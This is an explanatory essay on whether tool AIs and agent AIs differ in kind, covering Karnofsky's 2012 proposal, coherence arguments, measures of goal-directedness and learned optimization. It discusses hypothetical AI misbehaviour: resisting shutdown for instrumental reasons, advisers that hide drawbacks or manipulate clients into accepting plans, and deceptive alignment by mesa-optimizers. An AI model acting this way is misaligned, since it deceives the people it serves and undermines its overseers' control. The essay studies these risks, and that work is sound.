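# Tool AI and Agent AI: A Difference in Kind or in Degree?

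## The 2012 proposal: an AI that reports instead of acting

Tool AI and agent AI are two designs for advanced artificial intelligence. A tool AI computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent AI chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of an objective. A program that draws a route on a map is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started a lasting dispute about the distinction when he suggested that developers could build even very capable AI as a tool and that this would be far safer. Since then people have tried to distinguish the two in four ways: by whether a system reports or acts, whether it has goals, whether training can give it goals that nobody asked for, and whether it stays a tool once people put it to use. They still disagree about whether tools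 and agents differ in kind or only in degree.

The question matters because the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous start from a system with goals. In the simplest version, the system has a *utility function*, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The system then takes whatever actions lead to high numbers. Things such as money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any aim, and a goal pursued for that reason is called an *instrumental goal*. For example, a machine that maximises the output of a paperclip factory has a reason to stop its owners from switching it off, even if nobody programmed that reason into it, because it can't make paperclips while it is off.

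Two more terms recur in the debate. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into an output or an action. Every program that responds to input has one, whether or not the policy is based on a utility function. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions during training and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward, so the system can acquire a policy that nobody wrote down.

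### Two programs with the same first step

Karnofsky addressed his essay to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group working out how to give an AI safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints the part about tools. He complained that the Institute simply assumed an AI would have goals. He pointed to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, often cited for the claim about instrumental goals. The paper defines an AI as a system that has "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so anyone who accepts the definition has already accepted that an AI is an agent.

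Against this Karnofsky set two short programs:

- **Tool.** (1) Find the action A that gives the highest value of some parameter P, given a data set D. (2) Show the user A, the results it would probably have along the way, and other actions that also scored well.
- **Agent.** (1) Find the action A that gives the highest value of P, given D. (2) Do A.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's actions, as one could to any set of actions, but no such function drives it, and deceiving people would not serve any goal of the program. He thought it a category error to say that such a program wants something. For the same reason, he refused to equate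 it with the "oracle" of earlier discussions, which he took to be either a confined hostile mind or a mind carefully designed to want to help.

The argument assumes that programmers can separate step 1 from step 2. Karnofsky believed this was true of nearly all existing programs. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well list its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence in general involves listing actions and scoring them before taking any of them.

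Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied the same year with examples of software that acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their own memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Nobody replaces factory robots with bracelets whose lights tell a worker how to move. People notice the programs that consult them because those programs have a screen. I think programmers could have made most of this software request approval, but saw no point in doing so. Yudkowsky's examples therefore count against Karnofsky's forecast that AI would take the tool form by default, but much less against his claim that it could.

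Karnofsky also answered the objections he had met. One was that a system must collect data to score its options, which is itself a kind of action. In his design, the data set D is fixed, except perhaps for what the program can gather through a few simple actions known to be safe, such as running a web search. If more data would help, the program recommends collecting it and explains why, and people can relax their review of such requests one domain at a time. Another objection was that powerful AI will come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this must produce an agent. He doubted both claims. He argued that developers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool, and that a program able to improve itself would probably already be useful enough as a tool. A third objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He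 replied that such a person would also ignore research on safe goals, so the remedy was security measures.

Karnofsky had tried out much of this a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who defended the Institute's work. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argue over a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle intellectual tasks of every kind). Karnofsky wrote it out as a loop. The program builds a utility function from the user's request and goes through all possible actions. For each action, a prediction function estimates the outcome from the fixed data, and the utility function scores that outcome. The program then reports the action with the best score. This tool has a utility function for the length of one question, but uses it only to rank the actions.

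Tallinn saw that someone could easily join the separate steps by attaching a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the tool which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Asked whether such an extension would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, but he worried more about a person using it to seize control of the world than about a runaway loop. From the beginning, therefore, his claim to safety applied only to well-meaning users who accept checks on themselves.

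### What can go wrong before anyone reads the report

Tallinn also doubted that step 1 was harmless just because it was only calculation. He imagined a question-answering system working on a really hard problem, such as whether P equals NP (an open question about the limits of efficient computation), with powerful subsystems and perhaps more knowledge of physics than its builders. He asked what mechanism would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects. He called the prediction function "a rug" that hid all the open issues, since nobody had said how it would work. Karnofsky replied that a computer has to be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do when they think ahead. He could not see where applying a formula to given data would start to interfere with the world.

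Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the doubt further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its tenth chapter sorts possible AI systems into four "castes", which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly pursuing distant objectives. Bostrom described the fourth caste, the tool, as a system that its designers did not intend to be goal-directed.

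Karnofsky's distinction between reporting and acting separates the oracle from the genie in this scheme, whereas a tool is defined by its lack of goals. Grace treated these as two separate dimensions, oversight and goal-directedness, where oversight is how much people continue to have a say in what the system does. Most tools have a person in charge at every moment, but she could also imagine an unsupervised one, such as a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books. That program would act without asking, but it would not be trying to bring about any outcome, so it would have no goal in the sense that worried Bostrom.

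He argued that a tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent would need very powerful search and planning, which could go wrong in two ways. The search might return a solution that meets the user's formal criterion in a way the user never intended. Or the software, while planning its own work, might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. As evidence that search can produce surprising results, he described an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a part engineers considered indispensable. The winning circuit used the tracks on its own board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

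A user who reads the report has some chance of catching an unintended solution, but no such chance of catching an unintended way of working, which happens inside step 1, before there is a report. The oscillator is good evidence for the danger of unintended solutions. It is rather weak evidence for the danger of unintended ways of working, because although the algorithm exploited whatever its components could physically reach, it was searching for circuits and not for better ways to run its own search. Bostrom accepted that the search methods of his day were far too weak to be dangerous, but still concluded that it might be better to build an agent on purpose, with its values stored where programmers can inspect them, than to have agent-like behaviour emerge unplanned.

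Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, questioned whether a powerful tool has to be a search process. A program could describe the major consequences of a person's plan by applying one complicated transformation to the input, without testing many candidates against a criterion. If it did choose among possible descriptions, it could choose them for their accuracy, regardless of their effect on the world.

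Yudkowsky had taken a harder line in an earlier essay, which Grace quotes at length, arguing that a system needs goals even to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and it seems to prove too much, since a route planner also has to find one of a few good answers among many. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply was more specific about the algorithm. Google Maps cannot check every route, so a designer would start from a method such as A* search, which uses estimates of the remaining distance to skip most of them. Faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. On general problems the shortcuts matter far more, and the plan depends on them as well as on P. No computer could carry out Karnofsky's loop over all possible actions. Yudkowsky thought that running a human method of prediction on faster hardware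 would not be enough either. Researchers needed about thirty years to find a procedure that solves every position of the Rubik's Cube within 20 moves, and a planner that outdid them would have to invent such procedures for itself.

### Explaining a plan to a person

Yudkowsky counted four components of the Google Maps AGI whose workings nobody had explained: one that works out what the user wants, one that predicts the consequences of actions, one that finds a good plan without checking every possible plan, and one that explains the plan to the user. An agent built to serve its user would also need the first three, so he expected both designs to need the same specialists. Only the tool needs the fourth, and much of the proposal's safety depends on it.

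A recommendation can be hard to explain even when the program reports its reasoning accurately. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. An advanced planner might present a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no one could confirm just by thinking about it that the protein folds as predicted. A laboratory could at least make the protein and test it. A plan that is carried out once, across a whole society, can't be tested this way, so the user must either trust the answer or reject it.

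The natural fix is to require plans that people can understand, but then the program must score explanations. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show what may go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it, despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. Scoring explanations by how good the final outcome is can favor a false statement over a true one, since the false one may steer the user to a better result. Scoring them by the user's happiness rewards a program for persuading people to take drugs.

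This example does not clearly refute the tool as Karnofsky defined it, because it assumes a program that chooses its words by what happens after someone reads them, and in his step 1 the program scores the action, not the words. But in step 2 he asks for a "user-friendly" summary without saying how the program should tell a good summary from a bad one. Yudkowsky argued that any precise version would mention the user's mind, for instance by asking for a closer match between the user's beliefs and the truth. The reader would then be part of what the program is optimising.

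Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about exactly what people gain, and how much, when a person must approve an AI's suggestion, but had not got far in stating it precisely. Grace offers a partial answer in her discussion of genies that preview their plans. If a system is wrong about what people value and cannot identify where it is wrong, it cannot select the details of a large and complicated future that matter to them. For a preview to help, the system must identify a feature that might bother the user and be uncertain whether it would. Approval also has some value in stopping plainly monstrous plans, though it has the least value where the plan is hardest to summarise.

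### Ranking plans by their results if the client accepts

The fear of manipulation has a more definite answer than the fear of bad summaries. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report that pictures general AI as a collection of task-focused services, distinguishes two goals that a developer might set for an advisory system. The first is to give advice that produces good results. Advice produces results only if somebody follows it, so a system built for this goal will favour whatever gets its advice accepted, including distorted accounts of costs and risks. The second is to give advice that would produce good results *if* the client followed it. Manipulation does not help with this goal, because the advice is judged without regard to how likely the client is to accept it.

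An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A plan has expected value v if the client carries it out, the client agrees to it with probability q, and a refusal is worth zero. Plan A has v = 10 and q = 0.5, while Plan B has v = 6 and q = 0.95.

| | Value if accepted (v) | Chance of acceptance (q) | q × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Plan B | 6 | 0.95 | 5.7 |

A system that ranks by q × v recommends B, which is worse than A but more likely to be accepted. A system that ranks by v recommends A and leaves the client free to turn it down. If hiding A's main drawback would raise its chance of acceptance to 90%, the first system's score for A would rise from 5 to 9, so ranking by q × v favors hiding the drawback. The second system's score for A would stay at 10.

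Drexler did not claim the argument was new. Grace had made it in 2014, when she contrasted searching for a plan that would yield many paperclips with searching for a sentence that would get someone to make them. It is arguably also present in the 2011 loop, where the prediction function takes an action as its input, not a message about the action. In 2012, a commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that this left open whether the function estimates what happens if people implement the action or what happens if the computation outputs it. Drexler's proposal in effect requires the first.

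The commenter also asked whether the program would draw inferences about the world from the fact that people took the action. If only firms that are already rich adopt an expensive plan, a program that looks at what tends to be true when firms adopt it will attribute their wealth to the plan. Drexler's independence between value and acceptance holds if the program estimates what the plan would cause in the client's actual situation, but it can fail if the program treats acceptance as evidence. "Accepted" could also mean either agreeing to a plan at the start or carrying it through to the end. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, pointed out in 2012 that people can abandon a plan halfway if they dislike where it is going, so a system that judges plans by their actual results will favor ones that nobody can stop. Conditioning on the client's initial agreement doesn't remove that preference,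 and only conditioning on the client completing the plan would.

The method also does not make reports informative. In the example, the second system scores plan A at 10 whether or not it mentions the drawback, so it has no incentive to conceal or disclose it. Honest disclosure requires a separate standard for explanations, which is again Yudkowsky's fourth component. Drexler would have systems present several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. He acknowledged that avoiding options that meet an objective perversely depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

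His largest concession was that if developers' success depends on demand for their systems' output, competition may favour systems that optimise their advice to be seductive, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. Every developer could rank plans by v in good faith, but if customers chose products by something closer to q, the persuasive products would survive.

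Two advisory programs can therefore look identical to a user even if one ranks its plans by v and the other by q × v. Both only print text, and a person decides whether to carry out the plan, so Karnofsky's definition counts both as tools. The definition describes the interface clearly enough to classify most programs quickly, but it doesn't distinguish between these two ways of ranking plans.

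## Whether having a goal is a yes-or-no property

Two advisory programs that look the same on screen may still differ in what they aim at. On this view, a system is an agent if it has goals and a tool if it has none. A well-known argument implies that every sufficiently capable system will have goals, which would make this distinction pointless for advanced AI. The argument starts from *coherence theorems*, which people usually describe as showing that a system must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or else it will follow a strategy that some alternative beats in at least one situation and never loses to. A very capable system would presumably avoid such blunders, so it would look like an expected-utility maximiser, and one with a slightly wrong utility function sounds dangerous.

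Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising one does not make a system goal-directed. Let h be the whole history of what a system has observed and done, and let U(h, a) equal 1 if a is the action the system in fact takes after h, and 0 otherwise. The system scores 1 at every step and any other behaviour scores less, so the system maximises U. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, a program that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and Google Maps. It makes precise Karnofsky's remark that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions.

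The construction works because utility can depend on whole histories. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back. The trip was a waste of money if only the traveller's final location and bank balance count, but if the history counts, the traveller may just have wanted to see Paris. The theorems would constrain behaviour more if utility could depend only on the state of the world at a single moment, but nothing in them justifies that limit. The argument from coherence to danger therefore needs a further premise, that the system's preferences are about future outcomes. Shah objected only to inferring goals from intelligence alone. He did not deny that people might build systems with such preferences, and he expected that a system with an explicitly programmed utility function would usually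 behave as if it had a goal, since the function would have to be fairly simple.

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but considers likely behaviour more important. An outsider may be able to rationalise actions that conflict with the preferences actually producing them. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying a dollar more than it first offered and can't attend the classes it paid extra for. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases, but if it has ordinary preferences for gym access and money and weighs them inconsistently, both it and its makers have a reason to change it, and a more consistent rival may outcompete it. Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system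 waste less effort and pursue its goals more forcefully.

She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and she notes that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also says that the argument does not obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to be such a system, so any pressure on it would have to come from its makers or the market.

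The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more basic objection in 2023, arguing that there are no coherence theorems. The most cited result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not involve losing strategies. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may do neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but they may still have no preference. They might then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But they can avoid this by never taking an option that they like less than one they have already turned down.

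If Thornley is right, a system can stop wasting money without becoming an expected-utility maximiser, so the pressure Grace describes is weaker. This does not contradict Shah, who fitted a utility function to behaviour rather than preferences. Thornley's rule refers to past choices, so a utility function over histories can describe the behaviour it produces.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

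Since some utility function fits any behaviour, a useful definition of a goal has to require more. In 2021, Adam Shimi and two co-authors reviewed several definitions proposed on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Richard Ngo listed six traits of a goal-directed system: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Alex Flint defined an optimising system as any part of the world that reliably ends up in one of a few target states, which seems to cover a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. "Agents and Devices" (Laurent Orseau and co-authors, 2018) had already taken a statistical approach, using a system's behaviour to estimate the probability that it is pursuing a goal and is not "just a device". *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objected that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A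 rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might then pass for an agent that wants to stop the water.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can go left or right, but because of ice it reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30%.

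An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on what its actions achieve, so it is an agent. To identify its goal, the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, and then changes how slippery the ice is. A mouse that wants only cheese will no longer adapt to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position as a means to getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm using such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can alter every relevant link.

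Under this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The frozen policy that remains after training is generally not an agent, though a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to meet an objective, could be an exception.

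Language models are hard to classify under this test. A developer can freeze a model's parameters, tell it in the prompt that two buttons have swapped functions, and watch it press the other button. To apply the definition, the experimenter must choose how to describe the prompt. If the prompt is one of the model's observations, its policy has not changed, because the same rule has received a new input. If the prompt is a way of informing the model about the world, as one might inform a person, the model has adapted and counts as an agent.

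The test is more useful for finding which effects a system responds to. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to stop recommendation software from shifting people's opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. The software would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks. But if the developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and therefore what the software recommends. Its policy still depends on how its recommendations change people's opinions, and the original diagram of the system does not show this.

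### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a utility function predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

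To turn a utility function into a prediction, one needs to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. For a single choice, the prediction takes this form:

πᵦ(d | s) = exp(β · u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′, s))

Here s is what the system observes, d is an option, u(d, s) is the expected utility of that option, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β sets how strongly the prediction favours better options. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. If there are n options, the score of a policy π is

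MEG = max over β of E[ log πᵦ(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where E is the average over the choices that π actually makes. In words: choose the β that best predicts the system, find the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices the system made, and subtract what random guessing would have got. For a series of decisions, one adds up the differences.

In their version of the mouse example there is no ice, and the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

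| Moves towards the cheese | Average log-probability of the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (random) | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative and the cheese's location predicts the mouse's behaviour just as well. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score. The score is always zero for an outcome that the system cannot affect.

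A high MEG score also requires a goal that is hard to achieve by accident. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for the best possible policy in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to three, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would succeed. They then used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the same behaviour, and the scores for the two target sizes were nearly equal (34.3 and 33.6). With the larger target, the policy was heading for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one the researchers had set.

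The most serious limitation of MEG is that it depends on which variables one measures. Given a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions. This is Shah's construction again, and it means that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal very little. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the world afterwards. But if a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. Computing the score requires being able to run many policies in the same environment, and may be infeasible for large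 problems.

### A route planner under both tests

For example, suppose a planner chooses between two routes, each of which is faster half the time. It always displays the faster route, and a driver who takes that route arrives on time. The observation s is which route is faster, the choice d is which one to display, and the utility is 1 if the driver arrives on time and 0 otherwise.

If drivers sometimes follow the advice, displaying the faster route makes them more likely to arrive on time. A model with a large enough β then predicts the planner's choice with near certainty, so the planner's MEG is log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score is the same whether drivers follow the advice 90% of the time or 1% of the time. If they never follow it, the planner has no effect on when they arrive, and its MEG is zero. A program that only gives advice can therefore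 count as fully goal-directed, but the same program would not count as goal-directed at all if its users always ignored it.

The causal test gives a different answer. Suppose drivers start doing the opposite of whatever the screen recommends. The planner would then have to display the slower route to get them there on time. A planner with fixed code keeps displaying the faster one, so by this test it is not an agent, although the planner and its programmers together probably are. This seems the better answer for an adviser, because the planner's accuracy doesn't depend on how its advice affects anyone.

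The same experiment can distinguish the two advisory programs that looked identical to their users. Suppose clients become easier to persuade. A program that ranks plans by q × v will change its recommendations, provided its developers keep updating q to match what clients do, while a program that ranks plans by v alone will not. Both programs should respond to new information about a plan's consequences, so classifying each one only as "agent" or "not an agent" would miss this difference. An auditor needs to know whether the advice depends on the client's willingness to accept it.

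### Looking inside a language model

Behaviour alone can also mislead because a system may fail through misunderstanding its situation rather than lacking a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, to navigate to a goal on grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

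The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door in its way, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. A measure that considered only the goal in the prompt would treat those detours as noise, though they look more like a weak tendency to pursue something else.

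Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions, though it was poor at identifying walls. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. In a fairly open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves somewhat better than the reconstruction did.

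The researchers also edited the activations directly. The model's choices changed only when they edited every layer at once. Editing single layers at the points where the probes had found the map had no effect. The probes therefore show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it to make choices.

### Frames, scales and thresholds

The results so far depend heavily on how the modeller describes the system. In *Discovering Agents*, whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes its goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that a modeller can draw the same causal model with or without separate variables for how its parts work, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that includes them. In 2025, David Abel and co-authors claimed more generally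 that agency is always relative to an observer's frame of reference. This does not make agency arbitrary, since speed is also relative to a frame. But speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road, and researchers have not agreed on a comparable frame for agency.

Most scholars of AI ethics and governance no longer try to draw a single line between agents and other systems. Alan Chan and co-authors (2023), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025), and Margaret Mitchell and co-authors (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree, usually along several scales. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compile ways to measure five: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. They also show how much one-line definitions differ. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish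 tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that a language model direct its own process and use of tools. A program that books flights by following a fixed script could satisfy OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

Separate scales let a regulator target the property that worries them. A rule about unsupervised action, for example, can use the autonomy scale and ignore whether the system learns. But someone still has to decide at what score the rule begins to apply and, if it uses several scales, whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Many existing measures also track skill more than agency. One index of tool use that Lassiter and Bent describe awards a point for the best use of a tool and deducts one for misuse. A system that constantly misuses its tools would therefore get a low score, though it may need more oversight than a skilful one.

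A fixed cutoff on MEG has a similar problem. MEG's maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so the cutoff would catch some systems just for doing longer tasks. Dividing by the maximum removes that effect, but then the route planner scores 100% and the mouse that finds its cheese 80% of the time scores 28%. A law covering everything above half the maximum would regulate the planner and exempt the mouse. It would also treat the planner the same whether one driver in a hundred follows it or every driver does, so a rule meant to prevent harm would need a separate measure of how much the system can affect.

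## Whether a system trained to predict can acquire goals

A programmer can leave goals out of a route planner. The makers of a neural network have less control, because a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network performs well, and nobody chooses the procedure that those parameters carry out. A network trained only to predict might therefore contain a procedure that pursues a goal.

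Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that a system trained to predict could acquire goals, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that training has produced, and its objective is called a mesa-objective.

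The argument begins with the fact that training selects networks for their performance. If a mesa-optimizer picks the best policy for its own objective, training solves this problem:

θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π_θ for its policy, O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the mesa-objective. O_mesa affects the outcome only through the policy it produces. This premise needs little defence because it describes how developers train networks.

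The next premise is that search is a compact way to perform well on varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues support it with a simple model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Training has P bits of selection to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself in each situation, and it must divide the rest among all N situations. Each situation then gets

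(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x, so that x can be at most 100. With 5 kinds of situation, a network that does no searching gets 200 bits for each, while one that searches as much as possible gets 100. With 100 kinds, the network that does no searching gets only 10 bits for each, while the other still gets 100. A greater variety of situations therefore favours search. A preference for short programs may favour it too, since a procedure for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze. But a limit on computing time favours ready-made rules, and training that improves a network in small steps may never produce a search procedure if half of one is useless.

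Text is extremely varied and mostly written by people, which may make a system trained to predict it more likely to acquire goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people might require something like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". But a language model has only a fixed number of processing steps to choose each word, which may make goals less likely, although it can extend its reasoning by writing out intermediate steps.

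The last premise is that the search need not aim at the training objective. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things will score the same, and they will behave differently only when a door is another color. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and co-authors demonstrated a similar failure by training a video game agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. This shows that a skill can carry over to new situations without the intended aim, but the agent may have learned a habit of running right rather than a search for anything.

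### Planning without a lasting aim

In 2019 the argument for learned search was almost entirely theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues expected it mainly in more advanced systems. Researchers have since found planning inside trained networks. The clearest case comes from Thomas Bush and co-authors (2025), who studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no planning algorithm built in. They could read from its internal activations the routes it planned for itself and the boxes, and when they altered those representations, its moves changed accordingly. Its learned method resembled a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time.

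Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in a language model in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", became active before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in another suitable word. Arghal and colleagues, in whose grid experiments a model drifted towards a useless key, also decoded plans several moves long from its activations. After the model reasoned in writing, its activations carried less information about these longer plans and more about the next move. The decoded plans are weaker evidence of planning because, as with the decoded grid, the model may not use the information.

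There is now good evidence that training can produce planning, but a plan for reaching a rhyme is not yet a goal of the model's own. The plan serves a request in the prompt and ends with the line. The model also would not choose a different word because of what readers later did with the poem, so it lacks the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. The Sokoban network is closer to a mesa-optimizer because it aims at the same thing on every level, but it was trained to solve puzzles, not to predict.

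A predictor could even search hard without aiming to affect the world, if it searches only for the explanation that best fits the data. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer scores well in training only because doing so helps it pursue a different objective later. This requires an objective that extends beyond the current output, and none of these experiments found one in a system trained only to predict.

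### Characters with goals

The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in 2021 that recent models had shown the line between tool AIs and agent AIs to be "very slippery and unprincipled". He attributed this to scale and self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict some parts of its data from others. He thought agency was the default and would be hard to keep out of any interestingly capable system.

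A year later, the pseudonymous researcher Janus explained in an essay called "Simulators" how a model that only predicts could produce agents. A base model is trained only on text and learns what is likely to come next. Given the start of a story about a general, it can write the general's plans for winning the war, and it can write the enemy's plans just as readily. Janus called the model a simulator and the general a simulacrum. The laws of physics govern how a real general moves but don't share the general's aims, and Janus thought a base model was related to its characters in much the same way.

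Training gives this view some support, because the model always continues from what the original author wrote, never from its own guess. Training therefore doesn't reward guesses that would make later text easier to predict. A base model lacks the single set of goals that would make it an agent, but it isn't much like Karnofsky's tool either, because it predicts text rather than trying to answer the user's question. If a wrong answer is the most likely text to come next in that sort of document, the model will give a wrong answer.

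Yudkowsky objected in 2023 that predicting text is harder than writing it. To perfectly predict a scientific paper, a system would have to work out the experiment's result before reading it, which the paper's author never had to do. The system that produces a character may therefore be far more capable than the character and work quite differently. This makes the characters poor evidence about the system, though it doesn't show that the system has goals.

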